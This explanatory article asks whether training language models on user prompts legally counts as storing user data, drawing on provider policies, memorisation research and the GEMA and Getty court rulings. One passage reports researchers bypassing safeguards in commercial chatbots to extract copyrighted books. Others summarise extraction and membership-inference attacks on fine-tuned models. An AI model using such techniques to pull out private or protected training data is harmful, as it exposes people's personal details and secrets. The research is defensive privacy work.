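# Whether training a model on user prompts counts in law as storing user data

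## What happens to a prompt, and the argument that training is not storage

The provider of a large language model can train the model on what users type, then delete the text and keep the trained model. Whether the provider still stores user data at that point is contested in data-protection law and in the law of contract and confidence. The answer affects whether a person can demand erasure, whether a business can complain that a secret has left its control, and whether deleting the text settles either complaint. The question also came up in 2026 in a dispute between mathematicians and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over the mathematicians' prompts.

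A prompt here means everything a user gives a model in a session, including pasted text and uploaded files. The log is the provider's stored text of prompts and answers. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. According to the no-storage argument, a provider that trains on prompts and deletes the log no longer stores user data.

### A clinic manager's prompt

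The manager of a private clinic asks a chatbot to tidy a routine letter. She pastes the letter into a prompt that also contains the clinic's unpublished pricing formula and a note with a patient's name and diagnosis.

Training on this prompt might leave a model with a fact about a person, such as which illness the patient has. It might leave a business secret, which concerns no individual. Or it might leave only a skill, making the model very slightly better at tidying letters, with no trace of whose letter it was. A general claim about "training on prompts" will probably fit one of these outcomes better than the others.

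### Logs and written memories

Chatting does not by itself change a model. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, compared a language model to a function without memory, which takes in the conversation so far, works out what should come next, and starts from nothing when the user opens a new chat. He quotes an Anthropic engineer who described the company's Claude model as a static file that is loaded by tens of thousands of identical servers and never changes once loaded. So when the manager reads her tidied letter, the weights are the same as before she typed. Anything from the prompt lasts only if the provider's systems put it somewhere.

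AI companies first store a prompt in a log. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat that a consumer deletes is removed from the company's back-end systems within 30 days. If the user has allowed training, though, Anthropic may keep the data in its training pipelines for up to five years in de-identified form, which generally means without names and other direct identifiers. Chats that its safety systems flag can be kept for two years. OpenAI also deletes cleared chats within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and disassociated them from the account, or has to keep them for security or legal reasons. The legal exception can be large. Mireshghallah and Li's *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* describes a US federal court order that required OpenAI, from May 2025, to preserve consumer chats even after users had deleted them.

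De-identification affects the manager and the patient in the clinic example differently. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that before using chats for training, the company de-links them from the user's ID and uses tools to filter or obfuscate sensitive data. De-linking separates the chat from the manager's identity, but the patient's name is in the text itself, so only the filter can remove or obscure it.

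Providers usually keep business customers' logs for less time. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a standard limit of 30 days, with exceptions, for the API, the interface through which companies send prompts from their own software. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider agrees not to keep prompts and answers after responding. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the term similarly but makes one exception, for images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

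Zero data retention is separate from a no-training promise, in which a provider agrees not to train on a customer's content, and a provider can offer either without the other. In mid-2026 Anthropic required business users of its strongest models to accept 30-day logs, but said it had never trained on enterprise data without permission. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company dropped the requirement in September after customers in regulated industries objected.

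A second place where content can be kept is a written memory attached to the user's account. During a chat the system records a short note, and later chats include that note, out of the user's sight, in the text the model reads. The note is not stored in the model's weights. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,050 such notes from ChatGPT users who had requested their own data and donated it to the researchers. In 96% of cases, a search of the users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save" found no request to remember anything. About 28% of the notes contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 7% contained data from the categories that EU law specially protects, most often health, although OpenAI's stated policy is not to record such details unless the user asks. These shares are approximate, because a model labelled the notes and agreed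 with human annotators on only 74% of a sample. Still, a line about the patient's diagnosis could plausibly end up in the manager's account this way without her asking.

Logs and written memories are text, and users can read and delete the memories. The argument that training is not storage concerns model weights, so it does not apply to logs or memories.

### Weights for one user

A provider can also give a single user or customer their own small set of weights. *RoDeL* (2026) distinguishes content that a model holds as text in its context from content that it holds in its parameters, or weights. The usual tool for adding a personal set of weights is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). If one layer of the model is a large matrix of weights, W, LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer behaves as W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains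 about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 together contain 65,536. The add-on, called an adapter, is therefore small enough for a provider to make one per person.

Researchers have tried several ways of making an adapter for each user. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) describes one method that trains a separate module on each user's history and another that generates the adapter directly from a user's profile and past interactions. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes closer to keeping a running record. A second network reads each new batch of interactions, updates a compact numerical state for that user, and produces a new adapter from that state, without rereading earlier interactions. Xie, Liao and colleagues intend the system to run on the user's own device, partly so that sensitive histories need not leave it, but the mechanism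 doesn't depend on where it runs.

Other work adapts a model to a particular document. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a technique in which a model that has the document in front of it acts as teacher to the same model without it. Training adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities for each answer are close to the teacher's. Doc-to-LoRA replaces that slow process with a network that reads the document once and writes an adapter in under a second. On a standard reading test, the adapted model without the passage reached 82.5% of the unadapted model's score with it. Here the designers intend the model to retain the content, whereas memorisation means that a model retains specific training content as a side effect.

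Text is still the ordinary way to remember a user, rather than adapters. In *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, Derehag (2026) tested the method for MidBrain, a company whose memory system currently puts written memories into the context. When one adapter held a user's consolidated memories and individual past episodes stayed as text, accuracy on a personalisation benchmark was practically the same as with text alone (.391 against .390). But the savings were modest, and accuracy fell badly when several document adapters were used together. Derehag concluded that the practical case for replacing text is limited.

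### The shared weights of a general model

The no-storage argument mostly concerns the weights that every user shares. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, but does not train on business or API content by default, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic began asking consumers for permission to train on their data in August 2025, when it also introduced the five-year period, according to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Mireshghallah and Li regard Anthropic's change to training permission as a move to opt-out, and their survey found that all the major providers used opt-out by October 2025. They also point out that a thumbs-up can send a whole conversation to training even when the user has opted out.

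A company can train a model on prompts without teaching it to reproduce them. For example, in each training cycle, Cursor, which makes coding software, collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from use of its Composer model and turns them into reward signals that reflect how users respond to the model's work. Cursor then adjusts all the model's weights, tests the result and releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

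Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use what the user writes next. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method runs the model over its original answer twice, once with the complaint in view and once without, and compares the probability of each token:

advantage of a token = log (probability with the follow-up ÷ probability without it)

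Training makes tokens with a positive value more likely in future and tokens with a negative value less likely. In this example, the surplus words become less likely and the "yes" more likely. Training this way on about 14,000 real conversations improved several small models' results on tests of following instructions. If the clinic manager replied "shorter, please", the lesson would be about length. But the computer would still calculate the adjustment from text that included the diagnosis and the formula, and how much of such text remains in the model is an empirical question.

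A provider can delete one customer's adapter because it is a separate file, but the shared weights contain no separate file for the manager. Anthropic accordingly warns consumers in its retention terms that deleting a chat or switching training off keeps the data out of future training but does not remove it from training runs already in progress or models already trained.

### Personal data, processing, controller, confidence

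The main law protecting the patient is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 4 defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, which in practice means a living person. The patient's diagnosis is therefore personal data, but the pricing formula is not. Processing means any operation on personal data, so it includes collection, organisation and adaptation as well as storage.

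Article 4 also defines the controller as whoever decides why and how to process the data, and a processor as whoever processes it on the controller's behalf. These roles can change with the type of account. For people in Europe, Anthropic's Irish company is the controller of personal data used in training, according to Anthropic's notice on model training. When Anthropic processes data on behalf of a business customer, that customer is the controller, so a clinic with a business account would carry much of the responsibility.

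A duty of confidence protects secrets whether or not they concern a person, and in English law it can arise without a contract. Under *Coco v Clark*, reported in 1969, a claim for breach normally requires three things: information of a confidential quality, shared in circumstances that impose an obligation of confidence, and used without authorisation to the detriment of the party who shared it. In a 2004 case, Lord Nicholls based the duty on what the recipient knows or ought to know about the information, as quoted in *Breach of confidence*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. Both the diagnosis and the formula could fall under this duty.

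### The argument in six premises

Providers state parts of the no-storage argument in their help pages. OpenAI writes in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on", and the April 2025 version contained the same sentence. Anthropic writes that models "do not store text like a database" and cannot consult the original training data afterwards. Anthropic's sentence is narrower because it leaves open that a model might store text in some other way. Neither company goes on to claim that its models are outside the law. Both accept requests from people who object to the use of their data, and OpenAI acknowledges that answers may include personal information about people who appear many times on the public internet.

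The full argument therefore has to be put together, and its strongest version needs six premises:

1. Weights hold no retrievable content. Training adjusts numbers, and no query will bring the patient's diagnosis back out of them.
2. Holding something in weights is not storing it. Even if a trace of the prompt survives, a pattern spread over billions of numbers is not a stored copy in the legal sense.
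3. What weights hold is not personal data. It relates to language in general, and the patient is no longer identifiable from it.
4. Deriving or de-identifying data ends its protection. Weights are derived data, meaning information that calculation, inference or training produces from other data, and a chat without direct identifiers is no longer anyone's chat.
5. Legal duties attach only to what a provider keeps, not to the act of training. Once the log has gone, nothing remains for a duty to attach to.
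6. Contracts protect the text, not what a model learned from it. The clinic can insist on the deletion of its formula but has no claim on a model that has become better at pricing.

Under data-protection law, the argument depends mostly on premise 3, because the GDPR does not govern weights that contain no personal data. Premise 3 itself needs support, either from premise 1 (nothing about the patient can come out) or from premise 4 (what remains has lost its legal connection with him). Premise 2 matters less because processing is broader than storage. If premise 2 were true but premise 3 false, a provider would still be processing personal data when it used the model.

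Those premises cover only the finished weights. To show that the provider bears no legal responsibility, the argument also needs premise 5, because the prompt was personal data on the day of the training run. If the provider has kept a de-identified copy of the chat, premise 4 must hold for that copy too, or the provider has not deleted the log. Premise 6 is irrelevant to the patient, who made no contract with the provider.

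Premise 3 is not relevant to the pricing formula. Which premises the argument needs instead depends on what the provider promised. If the contract forbids only the retention of customer content, premise 1 or premise 2 would be enough. If the contract, or a duty of confidence, also restricts use, the provider needs premise 5 to excuse the training run and premise 6 to keep benefiting from it. Premise 4 matters if the contract has separate terms for derived or de-identified data. If the provider promised not to train on customer content, premises 1 to 4 do not help it, because the promise covers the training run itself, regardless of what the weights hold afterwards.

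## How much of a prompt stays in a model's weights

Researchers can test premise 1, that weights hold no retrievable content. They train a model on a text, check whether the model responds differently to that text than to similar text outside its training data, and then try to recover the text from the model.

### How one text changes the weights

A model reads text as tokens. At each position in a training text, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this forecast with the token that actually follows and calculates a loss:

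loss = −log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

The loss is near zero when the model was almost certain of the right token, and large when the token was a surprise. The program then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. This quantity is the gradient. Each weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

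Suppose the clinic manager's note reads "Mr Hale has sarcoidosis", and treat "sarcoidosis" as one token. If the model gave it a probability of 0.001, the push on that token's score is 1 − 0.001, or 0.999. If the model had already given it 0.95, the push would be 0.05. Unusual text therefore moves the weights more than predictable text does. There are also fewer ways to reduce the loss on unusual text. General knowledge of letters or medicine can't predict which illness Mr Hale has, so the loss on that token falls only if the weights come to link his name to the illness.

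A single training step on a prompt rarely creates a strong link between the details in it, and later steps on other people's texts can weaken that link. A fact is more likely to stay in the weights if it comes up repeatedly, because each repetition moves them in the same direction, or if it comes up near the end of training, because fewer later steps can undo the change.

Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that even the people who build a model typically don't know what information it retains or where in its weights. They still consider "store" an accurate technical word, because the weights encode information about the training data that determines which text the model is likely to produce.

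### What counts as memorised

Verbatim memorisation means that a model has retained a training passage token for token. Approximate memorisation allows small differences. For example, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) accepts up to five token edits in a 50-token passage. Extraction means getting memorised content out of the model, by ordinary queries or by an attack.

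Membership inference is an attempt to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. The usual method checks whether the model's loss on the text is lower than on comparable text from outside the training data. A successful attack doesn't reveal what the text says, but membership alone can be sensitive. If a model was trained only on one clinic's patient letters, anyone whose letter was in the data is a patient there. An attack's average success rate can also understate the risk to some people. *TRAP* (2026) cites an audit of medical imaging models in which the attack barely beat chance overall but identified some patients almost perfectly, disproportionately those from under-represented groups.

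These measures can give different results for the same text. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a finding by Sander and colleagues that the degree of verbatim memorisation does not necessarily predict whether a model will reveal the information when asked ordinary questions.

Chance matters too, because a model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same query can produce different answers. The probability p of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens with a probability of one half each give a p of about 0.001. If someone sends the same query n times, the probability that the passage appears at least once is:

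1 − (1 − p)^n

If a query has a 0.1% chance of returning the correct diagnosis each time it is run, running it 1,000 times gives about a 63% chance of getting that diagnosis at least once. A researcher who ran the query only once would almost certainly have found nothing. An attacker who ran it 1,000 times would still need some way to recognise the correct diagnosis, which would appear perhaps once among hundreds of wrong ones.

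A model can sometimes complete a passage correctly by guessing, without having memorised it. Cooper and colleagues tested for this with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public, using Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the model completed the next ten exactly for 7.54% of the passages in its training data. The expected rate without any memorisation was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. For 50-token continuations, the two rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so guessing accounted for a much smaller share.

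The same kind of comparison can reveal memorised text that nobody could realistically extract. For *The Da Vinci Code* and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues used a later book by the same author as the baseline. By that standard the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel. But only 12.3% of it would almost certainly appear word for word within 100,000 queries, and the least likely passages would take about 3 × 10^21. Premise 1 can therefore mean that the weights retain nothing specific about a text, or that nobody will get it out, and the second can be true where the first is false. (How likely extraction must be before the law treats the content as personal data is a separate question.)

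### Planted biographies and chats

Outsiders seldom know how often, or when, a text appeared in a commercial model's training. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, controlled both. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters (a parameter is one weight) on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They also trained matching models on the same text with extra documents mixed in. Some were short biographies built from a template, with details such as a birthplace, a university and an email address. Others were chats in which each speaker had a username and a persona. The researchers randomly assigned each document to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

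Sixteen copies of a biography in the smaller corpus were enough for an attacker who already knew the rest of it to infer the missing detail from the 8-billion-parameter model with close to 100% accuracy. This was the most favourable case, and accuracy was much lower when the attacker knew only the person's name.

After training on a single copy, even membership inference was close to guessing. The table gives the best score from any of four methods on the biographies, using the larger model and the larger corpus. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

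| Copies in the training data | Best membership score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.00 |

Less information leaked from the chats. When the attacker had a username and chose among ten personas, accuracy was close to chance. Accuracy at matching a persona to a username was at most 34%, for chats that appeared 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing.

With the same number of copies, memorisation was weaker when there was five times as much surrounding text, and larger models memorised after fewer copies than smaller ones. When Wei and colleagues inserted documents only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When they inserted them only in the last quarter, it memorised more than if the same documents had been spread over the whole run. They recommend putting sensitive data early in training. Training on prompts often comes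 late instead, as in Cursor's five-hour cycles, which adjust a model that has already had its general training.

These results suggest different risks for the two secrets in the clinic's prompt. The patient's note appears once, but the pricing formula may appear in every quotation the manager asks the chatbot to tidy over a year. A filter that removes exact duplicates might miss the formula because each quotation is different. The varied wording doesn't protect it either, since Hubble models trained on paraphrases of a biography, instead of identical copies, still produced personal details in response to new queries.

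### Capacity in bits per parameter

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a model can hold by training small language models on random data. Random data have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. Memorisation rose with the amount of data until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

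Other set-ups give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6-bit estimate with Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter in a test with random labels. Lemley and Cooper caution that the 3.6-bit figure comes from small models trained under very specific conditions and is easily mistaken for a general fact about language models.

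Taken at face value, 3.6 bits per parameter would let an 8-billion-parameter model hold about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Wei and colleagues put the training data for Meta's Llama 3 models at 15 trillion tokens. That leaves about 0.002 bits per token, so a model of this size cannot have memorised more than a small fraction of its training text. But a four-digit number in the clinic's formula takes only about 13 bits. The average doesn't show whether the model retained those bits, so capacity figures neither support nor refute premise 1 for a single prompt.

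### Extraction from deployed models

Providers also train commercial chatbots to refuse some requests and may filter their outputs. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such systems in August and September 2025, measuring how much of a book they could recover in long, nearly verbatim stretches. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get round safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1 but not in the other two.

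These were single runs with different settings, so the results can't be used to rank the companies. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. But the safeguards had evidently not removed the memorised text from the models, and in some cases they did not stop the models from reproducing it.

Lemley and Cooper report that Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download, generated a near-exact copy of an entire Harry Potter novel from a short snippet of its opening. The same procedure produced no near-verbatim passage from Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, but the output did name the book's main character, whom the query had not mentioned. The model may have picked up the name from other pages about the novel. For a patient, however, the link between a name and a fact is what matters, and a test that checks only for matching text would record this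 output as a failed extraction.

Books like these appear on the web many times. These examples disprove premise 1 as a general statement about weights, but they don't show that anyone could recover a letter that a user wrote in a single prompt.

### Fine-tuning on conversations and records

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, is closer to what happens with prompts. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines models fine-tuned on dialogues in which users book restaurants and hotels. After each turn, these models write a structured summary of the user's request, with details such as a name, a time and a phone number. The researchers generated many candidate summaries, ranked them by how likely they were to come from the training data, and checked the top 100. At best, 67% of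 individual details and 26% of complete summaries were real training data. When the researchers already had part of a summary, the best results rose to 100% for details and over 70% for complete summaries.

Those percentages describe the attacker's best guesses, so they do not mean that the bots exposed 67% of users. The bots also had an unusual weakness, because each turn of a dialogue was a separate training example and a detail from the first turn was repeated in every later one.

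Zhang and colleagues argue that the users' words were safe because the bots learned to produce summaries and used those words only as input. If that were true in general, it would help providers whose training methods use prompts only as context. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, using 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. The model was trained to write a follow-up plan, so patients' names appeared in the input but never in the text it learned to produce.

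After fine-tuning, the model was markedly more confident about the names across the records. The researchers gave a 1-billion-parameter model the words before a name and the name's first letter. It completed the name correctly 91 times, compared with 25 before fine-tuning. But the correct completions included only 15 distinct names both before and after, so a good part of the result reflects names that a model could guess. Without the first letter, the model got one name right, the same as before. The experiment is evidence against the claim that input text leaves nothing behind, but this method could recover only a little from that model.

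The clearest evidence on repetition comes from Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters using LoRA, the method that adds a small adapter to an unchanged model. The data contained email addresses and phone numbers that appeared between 1 and 50 times. The attacker knew the text leading up to each one. In one test they used the same 50 details at every level of repetition, so that differences between the details could not explain the result. For Google's Gemma 2 2B, the share extracted rose as follows:

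| Times in the data | Extracted |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% |

Training went through the data three times, so even a detail listed once was processed three times. Other models needed more repetition. Gemma 3 1B reproduced almost none of the details that appeared ten times, but 62% of those that appeared 50 times.

Two findings seem to conflict with these. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports that LoRA brought memorisation close to zero on a measure of plagiarism, and presents the method as a possible privacy protection. That study didn't plant the same private detail many times and then ask for it, so both results can be right. Szep and colleagues found that how often a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they extracted it. They used names as they occurred in hospital records, where many of the most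 frequent ones were in page headers irrelevant to the task. Noor and colleagues set the number of repetitions themselves, so their experiment is better evidence of the effect of repetition, but the hospital study is a reason not to predict leakage from frequency alone.

### The case that memorisation is rare

*LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026), an issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US think tank, makes the fullest case for something like premise 1. Stout accepts that models sometimes reproduce training text, but argues that this is rare and mostly happens with text that is repeated or highly predictable, such as licence notices and email signatures. He cites an early study of GPT-2 that confirmed 604 memorised passages among more than 600,000 outputs, or about 0.1%. In a later study of open models, between 0.03% and 1.4% of outputs contained recoverable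 training text. When recent evaluations gave leading models the start of a passage, the models reproduced the exact continuation in about 1% to 4% of cases. On Stout's account, a private person's one-off message is very unlikely to reappear.

Much of the other evidence supports his view. Text inserted only once into the Hubble models' training data was nearly undetectable, and Gemma 2 reproduced none of the details that appeared only once in its training data. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) trained small classifiers on medical sentences in four languages and compared models that had seen a given text with models that had not. They found no measurable difference for most texts, but 5% to 8% of texts in English and Italian showed one.

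These percentages are rates per output, so they don't show how many people's conversations a model has memorised. If a provider trained on ten million conversations and the model memorised one in 100,000, a hundred conversations would be in the weights. Many tests also check only the model's single most likely answer, so they miss text that repeated sampling would find. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that the extraction rate for *The Great Gatsby* from Llama 2 70B was 7.24% with the single-answer test and 20.91% with a test based on probabilities.

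Stout also defines memorisation as something that appears in outputs. This suits his question of when a model discloses personal information, but it settles by definition whether weights can retain a text that nobody has yet extracted. Lemley and Cooper treat extraction as evidence of memorisation rather than as memorisation itself, and the *Da Vinci Code* result supports them.

Premise 1 usually holds in practice for an ordinary prompt used once to train the shared weights, at least against the attacks that researchers have tried. A provider can't rely on it for every prompt, and it is weak for a secret that a customer's staff paste in week after week.

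### When the provider wants the model to remember

Stout's figures cover memorisation that happens as a side effect of training. Training a model to retain data on purpose changes the conditions that make memorisation rare, because the training data may be a single document or one person's history, and the program can repeat it as often as necessary.

One method is context distillation, the teacher-and-student technique on which Doc-to-LoRA builds. For many questions q about the document, training minimises:

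KL( teacher's probabilities given document and q ‖ student's probabilities given q alone )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. If training succeeded completely, the student would answer every question as though the document were in front of it. Many different questions also repeat the same content in different words. Wei and colleagues found that such rewording can help recall. With many repetitions, their larger model was better at giving a person's details from the name alone after training on paraphrases than on exact copies.

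How faithful the result is depends on what one measures. Doc-to-LoRA's 82.5% came from a reading test, so it shows how much usable content survived but is weak evidence about the exact wording. Noor and colleagues' adapters are a better guide to exact recall, even though their purpose was to study leaks. An adapter that returns 98% of the phone numbers and email addresses it was trained on could be used to look up people's contact details.

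Adapters also have enough capacity to store prompts. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per adapter parameter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and treats the figure as a lower bound. At that rate, a rank-8 adapter on one large matrix, which has 65,536 parameters, could hold about 16 kilobytes, or 2,700 words of plain text. A model has many such matrices. But on several smaller models, adapters trained on the largest datasets did not measurably memorise any individual sequence within the training time allowed, and on one of those models the adapter learned only the general statistics of the data. A page of pricing rules is therefore much easier for an adapter to memorise than ten years of correspondence.

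A system can also update weights while the model is in use. It treats each new stretch of conversation as training text, takes a few gradient steps, and answers the next question with the changed weights. Xie and colleagues built a system that does this with less compute by calculating a new adapter from a running summary of the user's history. The Hubble results on timing suggest that such systems should retain recent content best, and that older content should fade unless something reinforces it. There is little evidence yet that weights alone can hold a long personal history. In Derehag's test, the adapter that matched a text-based memory still had the individual episodes available as text.

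Even with these limits, the argument that memorisation is rare does not apply to deliberate retention. A provider that has built an adapter to answer questions about one customer's files can't rely on the low rate of accidental memorisation in a web-scale corpus. If only that customer can use the adapter, a stranger is less likely to extract the content, but the content is still there, and the product works because a query can retrieve it.

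### Differential privacy

A provider could try to prove that a prompt had little effect, instead of testing for leaks. Differential privacy is the standard way to do so. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and for any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose D is a dataset that contains the manager's prompt, and D′ is the same dataset without it. The formula limits how much more likely any result can be with D than with D′. Smaller values of ε and δ make this limit tighter. The usual training method, DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's gradient so that no single example can move the weights far, and then adds random noise.

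Noor and colleagues used ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001. With these values, if a model that had never seen the prompt had a one-in-a-million chance of naming Mr Hale's illness in reply to some query, training on the prompt could raise that chance to at most about 158 in a million, or one in 6,300. The factor e^5 multiplies the original chance by about 148, and δ adds another 10 in a million. This limit holds against every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, which no extraction experiment can establish. The model may still have learned something from the prompt, and the limit doesn't apply to the log.

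The guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. If each prompt is an example and the pricing formula appears in ten prompts, the limit for the formula depends on ten times ε. The factor is then e^50, which is too large to provide any useful protection. To protect a secret that a user repeats, the provider has to treat everything from that user, or from the whole clinic, as one example.

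Differential privacy often protects data better in practice than it guarantees. Noor and colleagues recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts on models trained this way, even for details that appeared 50 times. That result covers only the attacks they tried, since the formula guarantees almost nothing at 50 repetitions. Some models also became much less accurate. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gives about 33%, Llama 3.2 1B fell from 79% to 47%, while Gemma 2 2B fell from 87% to 74%. Szep and colleagues found that differential privacy cut the number of names they recovered from the hospital model by more than 60% on their broadest count, but training was unstable and results varied widely between runs.

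Differential privacy this strong is incompatible with deliberately retaining the same content. Suppose that an adapter gives the clinic's formula correctly 90% of the time, and that a model trained without the document would do so once in a million attempts. With δ at 0.00001, ε would have to be at least 13.7. At ε = 5, the adapter could give the right formula no more than about once in 6,300 attempts, which is too rarely to be useful.

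## When courts have treated weights as a stored copy

According to premise 2, a trace of a prompt that survives in the weights is not a stored copy in the legal sense. Judges in copyright cases have faced a similar question. Copying a protected work usually requires the owner's permission, so if a model's weights contain a copy, the company that made the model may have infringed copyright even if no user ever sees the work. In November 2025, a German court and an English court reached opposite results a week apart.

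### Nine song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, the German collecting society for music rights, sued two companies in the OpenAI group over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken" among them. The lyrics were in the models' training data, and ChatGPT produced large parts of them almost word for word in reply to simple prompts.

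On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favour, finding that both ChatGPT's answers and the models themselves infringed copyright. According to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that versions 4 and 4o "reproducibly contained" the lyrics. Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), drawing on the court's press release, adds that fixing the text in the model was a reproduction, and that an answer repeating the lyrics was another.

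The lyrics were in the training data, and the model reproduced them in response to simple prompts, so the court inferred that the weights contained them. It then decided that the form of storage didn't matter legally, because EU copyright law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". The court compared the weights to an MP3 file, which is still a copy of a recording even though it stores a simplified version.

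EU law allows some copying for text and data mining, which is automated analysis to find information such as patterns and correlations. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court applied this exception to preparing training data but not to training the model. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It also upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The case is now on appeal before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

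Some lawyers think the court misunderstood the technology. The law firm Simmons & Simmons published *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025) on the day of the ruling, before the full reasons were out. It makes two objections. The first is that an output results from the user's prompt as well as from training, so it doesn't prove that the text was in the model. The second is that an MP3 file always plays the same recording, whereas a model works with probabilities.

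Neither objection is very strong on these facts. A simple prompt doesn't contain a song's lyrics, so it can't have supplied them. Lemley and Cooper make this point against scholars who compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. With a brain scan, a separate system turns the signal into a picture, but in extraction the model itself generates the text. The model does compute probabilities, but a program that always picks the most likely token will normally produce the same text every time from the same prompt.

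In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik objects to the ruling on legal grounds. He argues that the court stretched the word "reproduction" to cover unintended memorisation, and so undermined the exception for text and data mining. He could be right even if the weights do hold the lyrics.

### Getty's photographs and Stable Diffusion

In the English case, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image-generating model. Tobitt (2025) reports that during the trial Getty dropped its claim about training because it admitted there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

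Getty's remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in infringing copies. According to IRIS Merlin, a legal database of the European Audiovisual Observatory, Getty had to prove that Stability had imported the model into the UK, or had possessed, sold or offered it there. Getty also had to prove that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe it was an infringing copy. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Getty argued the weights were an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have infringed its copyright.

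Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the claim on 4 November 2025. She accepted that a model could in principle be an article, according to the law firm CMS. But she found that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" and called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, she thought a model stops being an infringing copy once it no longer contains the copy.

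The size of the model makes her finding plausible for most pictures. Lemley and Cooper quote Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, who said in 2022 that the company had squeezed 2 billion images into a file of 2 to 4 gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, about enough for a single letter of text. But this is an average, like the capacity figures for language models, so the weights may still have retained parts of particular pictures. Lemley and Cooper also cite research that extracted training images from Stable Diffusion. The judge's finding is therefore best read as limited to Getty's pictures and the evidence at that trial.

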